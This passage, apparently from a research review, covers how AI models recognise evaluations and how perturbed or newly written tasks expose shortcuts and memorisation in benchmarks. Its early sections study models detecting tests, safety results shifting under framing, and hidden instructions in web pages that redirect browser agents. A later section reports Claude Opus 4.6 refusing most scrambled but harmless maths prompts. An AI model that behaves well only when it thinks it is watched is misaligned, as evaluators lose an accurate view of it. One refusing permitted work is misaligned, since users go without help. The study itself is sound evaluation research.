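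| HarmBench | harmful requests | 5.0% |
| IFEval | instructions to follow | 2.8% |

It marked real conversations about three times as often as HarmBench, a suite built only for testing. Besides format, the instructions also affected the rate. When they said that the interaction was an evaluation, the rate on HarmBench rose to 94.3%, and when they said it was not, the rate fell below 1% on every suite, including MMLU.

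The training may have strengthened the dependence on format. Donnelly and colleagues kept only test examples on which the model had already produced the sign, and most of these would have looked like exams. Before the training, the model had remarked on the evaluative purpose of 14% of HarmBench prompts. The trained model therefore seems to have become less sensitive to suspicious requests while remaining sensitive to exam questions.

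None of the methods for reading activations predicted the sign reliably. The best of ten probes had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four sets of prompts, and two other methods had medians of 0.717 and 0.632. Homogeneity within a set can also produce a spurious success. In BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems, every prompt began with "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. A researcher who tested a probe only on this set could have concluded that it detected awareness when it was only detecting the first word.

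### Leading models and more varied transcripts

Larger models may depend less on format. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models to classify prompts and explain their decisions, then had another model sort the explanations. For models with under 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned the format of the prompt or artificial details such as mock websites. Near 12 billion parameters, the share fell to about 60%, and most of the remaining reasons concerned the purpose of the prompt or a memory of a known benchmark. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but given this trend, Devbunova's result for an 8-billion-parameter model may not apply to much larger systems.

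The best evidence on leading models comes from *EvalDetectBench*. It contains 413 transcripts of tests from 29 suites, including several that developers use in their own safety reports, and 333 transcripts of ordinary use, including coding sessions, shared chats and agents that had misbehaved. Twelve models released between April 2025 and March 2026 scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top.

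Li and colleagues also found that the choice of questions can make models look less aware than they are. The Needham benchmark asked every model the same five questions, which were chosen because they worked well for GPT-4.1. Li and colleagues instead wrote or collected 20 questions. For each model, they tried every combination of up to five on a fifth of the transcripts and kept the combination that worked best. This raised AUROC by up to 0.08 for some models and did not raise it for others. Picking the best of thousands of combinations could produce some improvement by luck, but in a check on four models, most of the gain also appeared on transcripts that were not used to choose the questions.

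The wording of a question can even reverse a model's answer. GPT-5.4 classified almost none of the transcripts from two suites of practical work as tests when asked about the likely motivation behind them, but over 89% when asked where they came from. Both answers are defensible, since a benchmark can contain a task that somebody really needs done.

Another bias comes from the transcripts themselves. Most collections of ordinary use contain replies from many models, and those models have different styles. Li and colleagues had six models judge coding conversations that each of the six had taken part in, with about 50 transcripts for each pairing. All of the conversations were ordinary use, so the identity of the writer should have made no difference. In fact it explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. Every judge found Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the least test-like. (The identity of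 the judge explained another 27.08%, but a judge that says "test" more readily about everything can still have a high AUROC.)

A model could therefore appear to become better at recognising tests simply because the researchers had added more Claude conversations to the sample of ordinary use. Replacing the last few messages with new ones written by the judge barely helped. Even with nine messages replaced, who wrote the original messages explained 9.9% of the variation.

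Style seems to matter more than what users ask for. In another experiment, Li and colleagues shortened each conversation to the user's first message and the reply. The original writer then explained 2.8% of the variation, and this fell to 1.0% when the judge wrote its own reply to the same message. Claude's conversations also went from looking the least test-like to the most, so its style had made a slightly test-like set of requests look less like a test.

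Scores of 0.76 to 0.89 on varied, recent material are good evidence that leading models can often tell existing tests from existing examples of ordinary use, but weaker evidence that they can do so without relying on format. The tests and the ordinary use come from different datasets, and nobody has varied format independently of purpose as Devbunova did. About 76% of the test transcripts are chats and the rest show agents at work, while only 56% of the ordinary transcripts are chats. By the formula above, a detector that called every chat a test and every agent transcript ordinary use would score about 0.60. Differences in layout and style within each type could raise that score.

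Some cues involve more than layout. One transcript asks for a profit-and-loss spreadsheet and adds, "We will also grade your final message." Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated this as decisive evidence of a test, while GPT-5.4 reasoned that real work also goes through review. Understanding that sentence takes some grasp of what a test is. But if it appears throughout a suite, it is also a shared artefact, and a model that relies on it might not recognise a test without it.

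For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether a model recognises tests by their format. A model that behaves well only when it sees a multiple-choice question would still give misleading results on a multiple-choice safety test. Reliance on format matters more when researchers use an awareness score to predict how the model will respond to a new, more realistic test, because a model that depends on format may not recognise it as a test.

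### Effects on safety results

*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* (2026) argues that recognisable tests may misrepresent how models behave in real use, and that this undermines the conclusions policymakers draw from the tests unless evaluators address it. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside organisation declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because it considered the results unreliable, given how often the model mentioned being tested.

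It is less clear whether, and by how much, recognizing a test makes models behave better. Nayan and colleagues gave one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 2,587 tasks in two versions, one presented as real and the other as hypothetical, though a hypothetical task is not the same as a test. Outright refusals fell from 16.5% in the real version to 10.7% in the hypothetical one. But compliance hardly changed, from 11.2% to 11.4%, and most of the lost refusals became ambiguous answers.

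A larger experiment tested 35 models on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, using the original wording and four alternative framings. Of the 140 comparisons with the original wording, 21 showed a significant change in compliance. Only one did when Nayan and colleagues looked for keywords in the answers instead of having a language model judge them. A hypothetical framing raised compliance by 30 points in Qwen2-7B, though the average over all models barely changed. Repeating identical harmless prompts changed the results by only about 0.1 points on average, so noise in the procedure does not explain the effects.

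Telling models that a grader would assess the answer lowered average compliance from 18.0% to 13.2%, and telling them that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2%. These were the two largest average effects of any framing, and they are difficult to explain if models simply behave well for an examiner. The two framings describe opposite contexts but had nearly the same effect, perhaps because both suggest that the answer will have consequences. The experiment shows that framing changes safety results, but it gives little support to Nayan and colleagues' broader claim that benchmark scores are an optimistic upper bound on safety.

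They also intervened on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Pushing them towards the "test" side of a probe's direction at three layers made attacks succeed 7.5 points more often, while pushing them towards "ordinary use" made the model safer. A random push of the same kind did not reproduce the effect. The result is the opposite of what most people worry about, although it comes from one small model, and the same intervention made that model label practically every ordinary prompt a test.

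If evaluation awareness were a single trait, different measures of it should agree about which models have more of it. Nayan and colleagues compared six measures across their models and found a significant correlation in only one of the 15 pairs. Models that did better on the chat transcripts were less easily swayed by the framing of harmful requests (rank correlation −0.79, which barely changed after adjusting for model size). Scores on the chat transcripts were not significantly related to scores on the crossed data (−0.18) or to the strength of the probe's signal (−0.11).

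The traits may still be related despite these weak correlations. Most models scored near 0.5 on the crossed data, so much of the difference between them may be noise, which would weaken the correlations. With 32 to 36 models, a moderate true correlation could also go undetected. Still, nobody can currently use a model's score on one awareness test to work out how far to discount its safety results.

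Other studies also disagree. Donnelly and colleagues summarise research in which models that mention being tested, or that know how evaluators design tests, tend to score as safer. They also cite an experiment in which inserting such remarks into models' reasoning, or removing them, had small effects at most. Part of this disagreement could come from the difference between correlation and cause. A very obvious safety test may prompt a model both to remark on it and to refuse, without the remark influencing the refusal.

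*WARP* (Li, Chew and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the cause in tests of browser agents. These tests hide instructions in web pages and check whether the agent obeys them instead of its user. Six leading models were asked about runs from four such suites, and they classified over half of the runs on every suite as tests. On one suite, adding a notice that the task was a test made the hidden instructions succeed less often, while an unrelated notice of the same length did not, so extra text alone can't explain the change. The notice might still work by reminding the model to be careful, as the "real situation" framing seems to have done in Nayan and colleagues' experiment. An explicit notice is also a much stronger cue than most tests contain.

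WARP also generates new browser tasks that are meant to be more realistic. Attacks succeeded far more often on these tasks than on two of the older suites, and models recognised the new tasks as tests less often than tasks made without the rewriting step. Li, Chew and colleagues designed the new tasks to be harder as well as more realistic, so the additional successes may come from stronger attacks, from less suspicious agents, or from both. The results therefore don't show that the older suites made agents look safer than they are because the agents could tell they were being tested.

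## Changing the tasks: perturbation tests

Researchers can test whether a system depends on some feature of a suite by changing that feature and running the tasks again. A *perturbation* is a controlled change to an existing task. It can be as small as a new name in a story or as large as a new question about the same facts. These tests take fairly little work because the original tasks already exist, and they can reveal a shortcut that an ordinary score does not show. The results are easy to misread, however, because a change can also lower the score of a system that was not using a shortcut.

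### How to run a perturbation test

The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a feature that should not matter for the claim. If the claim is about planning the steps of a calculation, names and numbers should not matter. If it is about arithmetic, larger numbers may matter a great deal.
2. Change that feature and leave everything else alone.
3. Confirm that the new task has the intended answer and difficulty, ideally by having people solve it without seeing the key. Mistakes are easy to make, as when some of Devbunova's rewritten prompts included their own answers.
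4. Run the old and new versions in pairs, with the same model, settings and number of attempts. Run the old version twice, to see how much results vary by chance.
5. Analyse the results by template, with an error bar that allows for clustering.

Pairing each problem with its altered version matters because an average can stay the same while individual results change. *REVERSEMATH* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reversed maths problems by hiding one number, stating the original answer as a fact and asking for the hidden number. For example, an original problem might ask how many rolls a baker has left after filling 12 trays with 8 rolls each and selling 50. The reversed version says that the baker filled 12 trays equally, sold 50 rolls and had 46 left, and asks how many rolls were on each tray. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the model Qwen2.5-7B averaged 59.0% on both versions,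 but several models, including the Qwen ones, solved some problems only in the original form and others only in the reversed form.

Changing the baker to a florist leaves the solution the same, but reversing the question requires adding and then dividing. A lower score therefore means something different for each change.

If the score falls after a change that keeps the solution method the same and makes the task no harder, the system may have been relying on the old names, numbers or wording. That would weaken almost any claim about its skill. If the score holds steady, the system doesn't need those details, but it may still have learned a rule that works only on tasks built from the same template.

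A fall in score after a change that requires a new solution is harder to interpret, because the new solution may simply be more difficult. The fall is good evidence of a shortcut mainly when the system makes a telltale mistake, such as applying the old method. A steady score is more impressive after such a change, since a memorised routine would have failed.

### GSM-Symbolic and its reanalysis

GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) is a well-known test that keeps the solution steps the same. Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 variants of each with new names and numbers, or 5,000 in all. They tested 25 models, reported that scores consistently fell on the variants, and concluded that the models lacked genuine logical reasoning.

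Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the models, all open and with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Nineteen scored lower on the variants, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. Chance could account for some of the drop, because each model's score on the originals came from only 100 questions.

They used a mixed model, which psychologists use to avoid the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. It gives every template its own baseline, because some problems are harder than others, and estimates one shift that applies to the variants of every template. To measure the uncertainty, the researchers drew 100 templates at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and refitted the mixed model. They did this 2,000 times for each language model. Because they drew whole templates, 50 variants of one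 problem were not treated as 50 independent observations.

The mixed model expresses the shift as an odds ratio, where 1 means no change. If a language model solves 80% of the questions from a template, its odds of success are 4 to 1. An odds ratio of 0.5 for the variants cuts those odds to 2 to 1, a success rate of 67%.

Only eight of the 20 models changed significantly. Running 20 tests makes a false alarm more likely, and after a correction for this, only phi-2's change remained significant.

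Długosz and colleagues also found that the variants used larger numbers than the originals, whereas Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase in the range. At one cutoff, the share of numbers below it was 12 percentage points lower in the variants. To control for number size, the reanalysis gave each question a number load, the sum of the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers. The baker problem has a load of log 12 + log 8 + log 50, or about 3.7, and an extra zero on all three numbers would raise it by 3. Adding this load to the mixed model shows whether variants are still harder than originals with the same load.

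| Model | Originals | Variants | Odds ratio | Odds ratio after control for numbers | Still significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60% | 39.7% | 0.23 | 0.31 | yes |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36% | 27.5% | 0.50 | 0.66 | no |
| Gemma-7B-it | 31% | 22.8% | 0.50 | 0.58 | no |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69% | 61.1% | 0.43 | 0.40 | yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87% | 79.4% | 0.33 | 0.59 | no |
| Llama-3-8B | 55% | 47.4% | 0.49 | 0.45 | yes |
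| Gemma-2B | 19% | 12.0% | 0.42 | 0.49 | no |
| Mathstral-7B | 82% | 75.1% | 0.47 | 0.49 | yes |

With the control, the drops for four of the eight models were no longer significant, but this does not mean that large numbers explain all four. Gemma-2B's estimated effect hardly changed. Its odds ratio after the control was the same as Mathstral's, which remained just within the significance threshold, while Gemma-2B's fell just outside it. Phi-3.5-mini is the clearest case in which larger numbers account for much of the drop.

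A different prompt gave better evidence about phi-2. When the researchers asked models to write a short Python function for a computer to run, phi-2 scored 63.0% on the originals, barely different from before, and 66.6% on the variants, a rise of 27 points. Phi-2 could evidently set up most of these calculations, and its trouble with the variants was largely in carrying them out. Długosz and colleagues attributed the results for Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral to patterns learned in training only because they could find no other explanation.

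The reanalysis is stronger evidence against a sweeping claim about reasoning than it is for the models' robustness. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score fell by 7.1 points but still counts as unchanged, because 100 originals are too few to detect a drop of that size reliably. More variants would hardly help, since the comparison would still depend on the same 100 originals. The 19 falls are also not 19 independent signs of a real effect. Every model was tested on the same originals, so if those were slightly easier than their variants, as the numbers suggest, most models' scores would fall together.

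### New stories for the same calculations

Newer models lose less on GSM-Symbolic. In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 model configurations (12 models, two of them at two levels of reasoning effort). The average loss was 2.4 points, and seven configurations had a significant loss. They then changed the problems more substantially, giving each one a new story but keeping its numbers, calculation and answer. In one example, a spreading plague became a spreading rumour.

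Language models wrote the stories, either from the original question or from its worked solution alone. A program checked that the numbers matched, another model checked the answer, and the researchers discarded variants that shared too many words with the original or with one another. People then reviewed every remaining variant. The researchers applied this method to the 100 GSM8K problems, to a sample of their GSM-Symbolic variants, and to GSM-Plus variants of the same problems. GSM-Plus is an older set that rewords problems, adds irrelevant sentences and changes the arithmetic.

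The last step, a strictness filter, had a large effect on the results. Three reference models attempted every variant, and a variant stayed if at least one model failed it. If all three solved it, Singh and colleagues suspected that it was too easy or too close to the original, and kept it only if its word similarity to the original fell within a certain range. The medium setting used a range of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same words in the same proportions. The strictest setting removed every variant that all three models solved.

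The table gives the loss in points compared with the original GSM8K problems. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 used medium reasoning effort.

| Variant set | Filter | Variants | Average loss | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic | – | – | 2.4 | 1.3 | 5.2 | 0.9 |
| GSM-Plus | – | – | 5.4 | 3.8 | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| GSM8K, new stories | none | 685 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| | medium | 300 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
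| | strictest | 111 | 12.0 | 6.7 | 13.5 | 12.7 |
| GSM-Symbolic, new stories | none | 2,525 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 6.4 | 3.3 |
| | medium | 1,150 | 8.3 | 7.6 | 11.8 | 6.7 |
| | strictest | 391 | 26.2 | 24.7 | 31.9 | 25.9 |
| GSM-Plus, new stories | none | 1,436 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| | medium | 637 | 13.5 | 9.1 | 18.4 | 11.5 |
| | strictest | 279 | 27.7 | 19.4 | 31.6 | 25.5 |

At the medium setting, GPT-5's score fell least on the GSM8K and GSM-Plus stories, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell least on the GSM-Symbolic ones. The paper emphasises results at the medium and strictest settings and concludes that new stories lower scores much more when combined with other changes. The unfiltered results give little support to this conclusion. Models lost 5.0 points with new stories on top of GSM-Plus, compared with 5.4 with GSM-Plus alone.

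### How selection lowers scores

A filter like this can produce a drop in score even if changing the tasks has no effect. Suppose the model under test solves 90% of both the originals and the variants. The variants that every reference model solves make up 80% of the set, and the model under test gets 95% of those right and 70% of the rest (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%). If the filter keeps only the rest, the model scores 70% and appears to have lost 20 points, because the filter has removed easy variants but left the easy originals in place.

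Singh and colleagues kept the reference models out of the main evaluation, but this doesn't prevent the problem, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. It is reasonable to filter out variants that hardly differ from the originals, since they test very little. But at the medium setting, the filter also removes very different variants if all three reference models solved them, and these are among the best evidence that models can cope with a new story. A fair comparison would put the originals through the same filter. Without that comparison, the unfiltered loss of about 2 points is the best estimate of the new stories' effect. That loss was significant for 11 of the 14 configurations, so it is probably real, though small.

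Scoring a model only on tasks it has already solved causes a similar bias. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on security challenges that require analysing a compiled program to recover a hidden string. It reran each agent on the challenges that agent had solved, after changing their names or rewording their descriptions. On picoCTF, the easier of two suites, no agent lost more than 5 points. On NYU-CTF, Claude Opus 4.7 lost 7.7 points with either change, OpenAI's Codex model lost 18.8 with new names and 12.5 with reworded descriptions, and GPT-5 lost 30 and 25 respectively.

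Every agent started from 100% by construction, so its score could only stay level or fall. Each result also came from a single attempt, and an agent that solves a challenge three times in four will fail a quarter of its repeat attempts even if the challenge is unchanged. The groups were also small. Codex had solved about 16 of the NYU-CTF challenges, so its larger drop amounts to about three challenges.

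The pattern across the two suites fits run-to-run variation better than memorisation. If memorisation explained the drops, they should be larger on picoCTF, where Claude Opus 4.7 could produce 7.4% of the flags from the descriptions alone, than on NYU-CTF, where no model could produce a complete flag that way. But the agents solved most picoCTF challenges and fewer than half of the NYU-CTF ones, so their successes on NYU-CTF were probably less repeatable. Rerunning the unchanged challenges would have shown how much of each drop came from run-to-run variation.

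### Changes that defeat the original method

In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) made two new versions of each of 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a collection of American competition problems. The *simple* version can be solved the same way as the original. The *hard* version looks almost the same, but the original method no longer works. Twelve doctoral students wrote the changes, kept them as small as possible, and made sure both new answers differed from the old one. A second annotator checked every answer.

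In one original problem, three people are chosen at random from ten sitting around a table, and the chance that they were sitting next to each other is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a set order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must therefore sit in the middle, which reduces the answer to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reasoned correctly that the three must be sitting together, but then gave the original answer of 1/12.

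All 18 models did worse on the hard versions. The figures for four of them are typical of the stronger models:

| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

(The paper's headline drop of 16.5 points for o1-mini compares the hard versions with the simple ones. Against the originals, the drop is 15.8.)

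Annotators were told to produce problems that require deeper understanding and harder skills, so even a perfectly flexible solver would be expected to lose points. These drops alone therefore do not show that models apply old methods blindly. The mistakes are more informative. Huang and colleagues sampled 20 errors from each model and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorised methods or assumptions. If that sample is typical, old methods account for 8 or 9 of the points that o1-mini lost, or a little over half. But with only 20 errors, the true share of o1-mini's errors due to old methods could plausibly be between about 20% and 60%.

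Reversing a problem also stops its original method from working, but it doesn't reliably make the problem harder. Zhao and colleagues tested 20 open models on six suites and found that some scores fell and others rose. On the 2024 AIME contest, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell from 56.8% to 37.5%. On the 2025 contest, Gemma3-27B rose from 16.4% to 43.6%. The paper suggests that low starting scores and the small number of problems may explain such gains. The hidden number may also be easier to guess than a contest answer, since it is often a small whole number. A model's change in score on reversed problems therefore reflects both its flexibility and whether the problems became easier or harder.

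### The same problem in a scrambled layout

Other tests change only how a problem looks on the page. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applies 13 reversible changes to AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, keeping the numbers, logic and answers the same. Some changes reverse the order of the words or the letters within them. Others alternate the words of two problems, swap terms for their opposites and supply a list of definitions, or write the text back and forth across a grid. Each prompt tells the model to decode the problem before solving it and explains the rule, except for one change that only adds double negatives.

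GPT-5.4 lost an average of 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%. Open models lost much more, with average drops of 47% for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 53% for Nemotron-7B. Some open models scored zero when the changes broke words into scattered letters. Developers have since released stronger models, but the results for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro already suggest that the best models depend little on the usual layout of a maths problem.

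Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but this drop is almost no evidence of its mathematical ability. It refused most of the prompts that involved rearranged symbols, perhaps because its safety training led it to treat them as attempts to bypass its safeguards. Counting refusals as wrong answers puts it level with Nemotron-7B, which attempted the problems and failed.

Decoding the text is an extra task, so the open models may have failed at that and not at the mathematics. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65% when it ran up and down the columns. The mathematics was identical, so the 34-point difference must come from reading the columns and the effect of that on solving the problem. Grading models on decoding alone would separate decoding failures from mathematical ones. The test also can't rule out memorised answers, because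 a model that decodes the text correctly can recall the answer to the original contest problem as easily as before.

### Why a score falls

When a score falls after a perturbation, the system may have relied on a memorised pattern, the new tasks may be harder, or some of them may be faulty. Testing each explanation requires a different control.

Memorisation should affect only tasks that a model could have seen, while added difficulty should affect all tasks. A test can therefore make the same change to familiar and unfamiliar tasks and compare how much scores fall. MATH-Perturb allows this comparison because it takes problems from both the training and test halves of MATH. MetaMath-13B solved 32.3% of the original training problems but only 7.3% of their simple variants. On problems from the test half, it solved 5.2% of the originals and 7.8% of the variants. New numbers made the problems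 harder only where the model had seen the originals in training. o1-mini's loss on the hard versions was about as large for test problems (17.4 points) as for training problems (14.6), but this result is less decisive because both halves are public and the model may have seen both. Tasks newer than the model are a better choice for the unfamiliar set, and Chen and colleagues used recent bugs in this way when they disguised code repositories.

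Wrong answers can also reveal memorisation. Singh and colleagues found a faulty variant of a problem about mixed drinks that gave the water content of a peach drink as 60% instead of the original four-sixths. Llama 4 Maverick used two-thirds in its calculation, a figure that appeared only in the original, and reached the original answer of 14 litres. In a larger search for such errors, Zhao and colleagues found that models gave the original answer to 2.9% of reversed MATH-500 problems, but to 0.4% of those from AIME 2025 and 0.2% from a suite published in 2026. The lower rates on newer suites are consistent with memorisation, but a reversed problem states the original answer as a given, so a model could have copied it from the prompt.

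To rule out added difficulty, researchers can match the old and new tasks on whatever makes them hard, adjust for it statistically, or remove the difficult part. Długosz and colleagues did the last two by controlling for large numbers and having models use a computer for the arithmetic. A more general check is to have people attempt both versions. This is needed because a new story can make a problem harder even when the calculations are meant to stay the same, as in GSM-SEM. In one variant, a shopper spends all but $11 of $1,100, and in another she has 1% of her money left. The second version adds a step, and Singh and colleagues report that models often did worse on it.

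Variants written by a program or language model are particularly at risk of being faulty. One GSM-Symbolic template produced a question about how much a man earns by selling all six cod he catches, but it gives the weights of only the first (54 kg), the second (46 kg) and the last (23 kg). The template varies the number of fish but always lists three weights, so the same fault could affect nearly all of its 50 variants, or about 1% of the suite.

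Singh and colleagues also tried their method on a set of puzzles about schedules. Two models lost about 5 points, and Singh and colleagues suggested memorisation as a possible reason. However, the example they print has no correct option. The period that covers both a restaurant's happy hour and its dinner service is 2pm to 10pm, but the answer key gives 2pm to 8pm. If many variants had similar faults, these could account for the whole drop.

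Researchers can check the new tasks for faults by having people solve them independently and comparing their answers with the key. Checking only the tasks that a model got wrong takes less work, and Huang and colleagues did this for every problem on which o1-mini disagreed with their key. This finds faults that lowered the model's score but misses those that raised it. The original tasks can also be faulty. One GSM8K problem requires calculating a worker's pay for April but doesn't specify how many weeks to count, and models did better on a variant that specified four.

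### What variants of one template still share

Even sound variants of one template remain alike, because they share a solution and usually much of their wording. In the GSM-Symbolic reanalysis, Gemma-2-27B-it got all 51 versions (the original and its 50 variants) right or all 51 wrong for 56 of the 100 templates. If its results had been independent, at its overall accuracy of 88%, only about one template in 850 would have been all right or all wrong. If the correlation within templates (ρ) were 0.5, for example, the 5,000 variants would give about as much precision as 196 independent problems.

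Singh and colleagues recommend generating fresh variants for every test, which makes the exact text harder to memorise but doesn't change this. Their variants keep the numbers and the final answer, so a model that recognises the numbers could still recall the result. Changing the numbers as well would prevent that, but a model could still pass by using a rule that fits the template. The system that filled in old database queries with new names would also have passed a test that changed only the names.

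Zhao and colleagues compared the two kinds of change. They took GSM8K problems that models still solved after GSM-Symbolic had changed the names and numbers, then reversed those problems. The models failed many of the reversed versions. Reversal may have made some problems harder, but the result shows that a steady score across one template's variants is little evidence that a model can answer a different question built from the same facts.

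## New tasks: held-out variants

Variants of one template share a solution, so supporting a broader claim about a system's ability requires newly written tasks. A *held-out variant* is a new task that tests the same ability as the suite and that its makers keep away from developers and out of training data. The conclusions that results on held-out variants can support depend on how much the tasks differ from the original suite.

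| What is new | Example | Claim that a steady score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Details within an old template | The baker becomes a florist, with other numbers | The system does not depend on the original names and numbers |
| The task, made by the same recipe | New grade-school word problems by new writers | The score holds for other tasks from the same source |
| The environment | Bugs in repositories that the suite never used | The skill carries over to the same work in unfamiliar settings |
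| The field of work | Physics code, for an agent tested on medical code | The skill carries over to other fields |

When new tasks differ more from the benchmark suite, a steady score supports a broader claim, but a drop is harder to explain. If an agent does worse on new Django bugs, either the bugs are harder or it had memorised the old ones. If it does worse on a company's private code, the programming language, the amount of code, the bug reports and the tests may all have changed too.

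### Rebuilding ImageNet and GSM8K

By 2019, researchers had competed on the same ImageNet test photographs for almost a decade, and many suspected that their classifiers had become tuned to those photographs. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) built a new test by following the original procedure. The new photographs came from the same website, Flickr, and a similar period. At least ten online workers looked at each photograph and judged whether it showed a given object. The share who said yes is the photograph's *selection frequency*, and a low value usually means that the object is hard to recognise. For each of 1,000 categories, Recht and colleagues picked ten photographs whose selection frequencies matched those of the original test.

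Every model did worse on the new photographs, by roughly 11 to 14 points. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The rankings hardly changed, though, and a straight line described the relation well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2.

A model that scored 10 points higher than another on the old photographs scored about 11 points higher on the new ones. Tuning does not easily explain this. Later models had gone through more rounds of selection on the old photographs, so if tuning explained their progress, their gains should have been smaller on the new photographs than on the old. Recht and colleagues admit that tuning could still have inflated every model's score by about the same amount.

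They blamed difficulty instead. They assembled two other sets of correctly labelled photographs from the same pool of candidates. Average accuracy was 3.2 points lower than on the original for the set that required a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and 2.1 points higher for the set with the most easily recognised photographs.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains why the matched set was harder. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of selection frequency. The Flickr candidates included many hard photographs, while the ImageNet ones had already passed a similar check. A Flickr photograph that nine out of ten workers recognised was therefore more likely than an ImageNet one with the same score to be a hard photograph with a lucky result. When Engstrom and colleagues showed the photographs to 40 new workers each, the average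 selection frequency was 85.2% for the original set and 80.7% for the new one. After they corrected for this bias, only 3.6 points (±1.5) of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. The same bias can affect any new set that researchers match to an old one on a noisy measure of difficulty, such as the scores of a few testers.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of new problems modeled on GSM8K. Human writers saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one with a specified number of steps, without help from a language model. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,419 passed a check in which a second person solved the problem without seeing the answer, and 1,375 of those passed a final audit. The researchers then dropped 170 to make the answers about as large as GSM8K's, leaving 1,205.

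The two sets seem to be about equally hard for people. Annotators solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes. They correctly picked out the one GSM1k problem in a group of five 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size. The leading models of the time did about equally well on both. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to drop more, which suggests that they had partly memorised it, but this association left most of the variation unexplained (r² = 0.36). With 1,205 problems, a drop of two or three points for one model could be chance, so a pattern across a whole family is better evidence.

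Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved over half of the new problems. It lost 20 points on the GSM-Symbolic variants, where larger numbers made the arithmetic harder.

### New repositories for coding agents

In February 2026, OpenAI argued against SWE-bench Verified, citing faulty tests and memorised fixes. To check for memorisation, it had GPT-5 try to elicit details of each task from three other models over up to 15 turns. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the official fix, including line numbers, from a prompt that identified the task only by its ID. OpenAI recommended a newer suite, SWE-bench Pro, on which the same procedure found fewer signs of memorisation and no model reproduced a complete fix.

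*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, with no more than 100 tasks from any one repository. The tasks are divided into three sets that share no repositories. The public set has 731 tasks from 11 repositories, and the commercial set has 276 tasks from 18 private startup codebases. The third set, 858 tasks from 12 repositories, stays hidden for future checks. Deng and colleagues expect the open repositories' licences to discourage developers from training on the code.

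When SWE-bench Pro appeared, leading models scored under 25% on it and over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Familiarity can't explain most of that gap, because the new tasks are also much bigger. Their official fixes change an average of 107 lines in four files, while 161 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks need only one or two lines. Scores also depend heavily on how a task is described. People had added a list of requirements to each SWE-bench Pro task, and when Deng and colleagues removed the added details, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% in the same repositories. The tests checked for names and behaviour that the original descriptions had left out.

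Comparing the public and commercial sets is fairer, since Deng and colleagues built both the same way. Scale AI, which made the suite, reports on its page *SWE-Bench Pro* that Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% on the public set and 17.8% on the commercial one. Even if all the tasks were independent, the margin of error on this 4.9-point difference would be about 5.4 points. Morph, a software vendor, lists a wider gap for a newer model, Muse Spark 1.1, at 61.5% and 51.5%. The margin on this 10-point difference is about 7 points if the tasks are independent, but about 11 if results within a repository have a correlation (ρ) of 0.05.

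A reliable gap would still have two possible causes. Commercial code may be more complex, as Deng and colleagues think, and it is also less familiar to the models. Researchers could help separate these causes by timing engineers who know neither kind of codebase on tasks from both.

### From 23.3% to 80.3%

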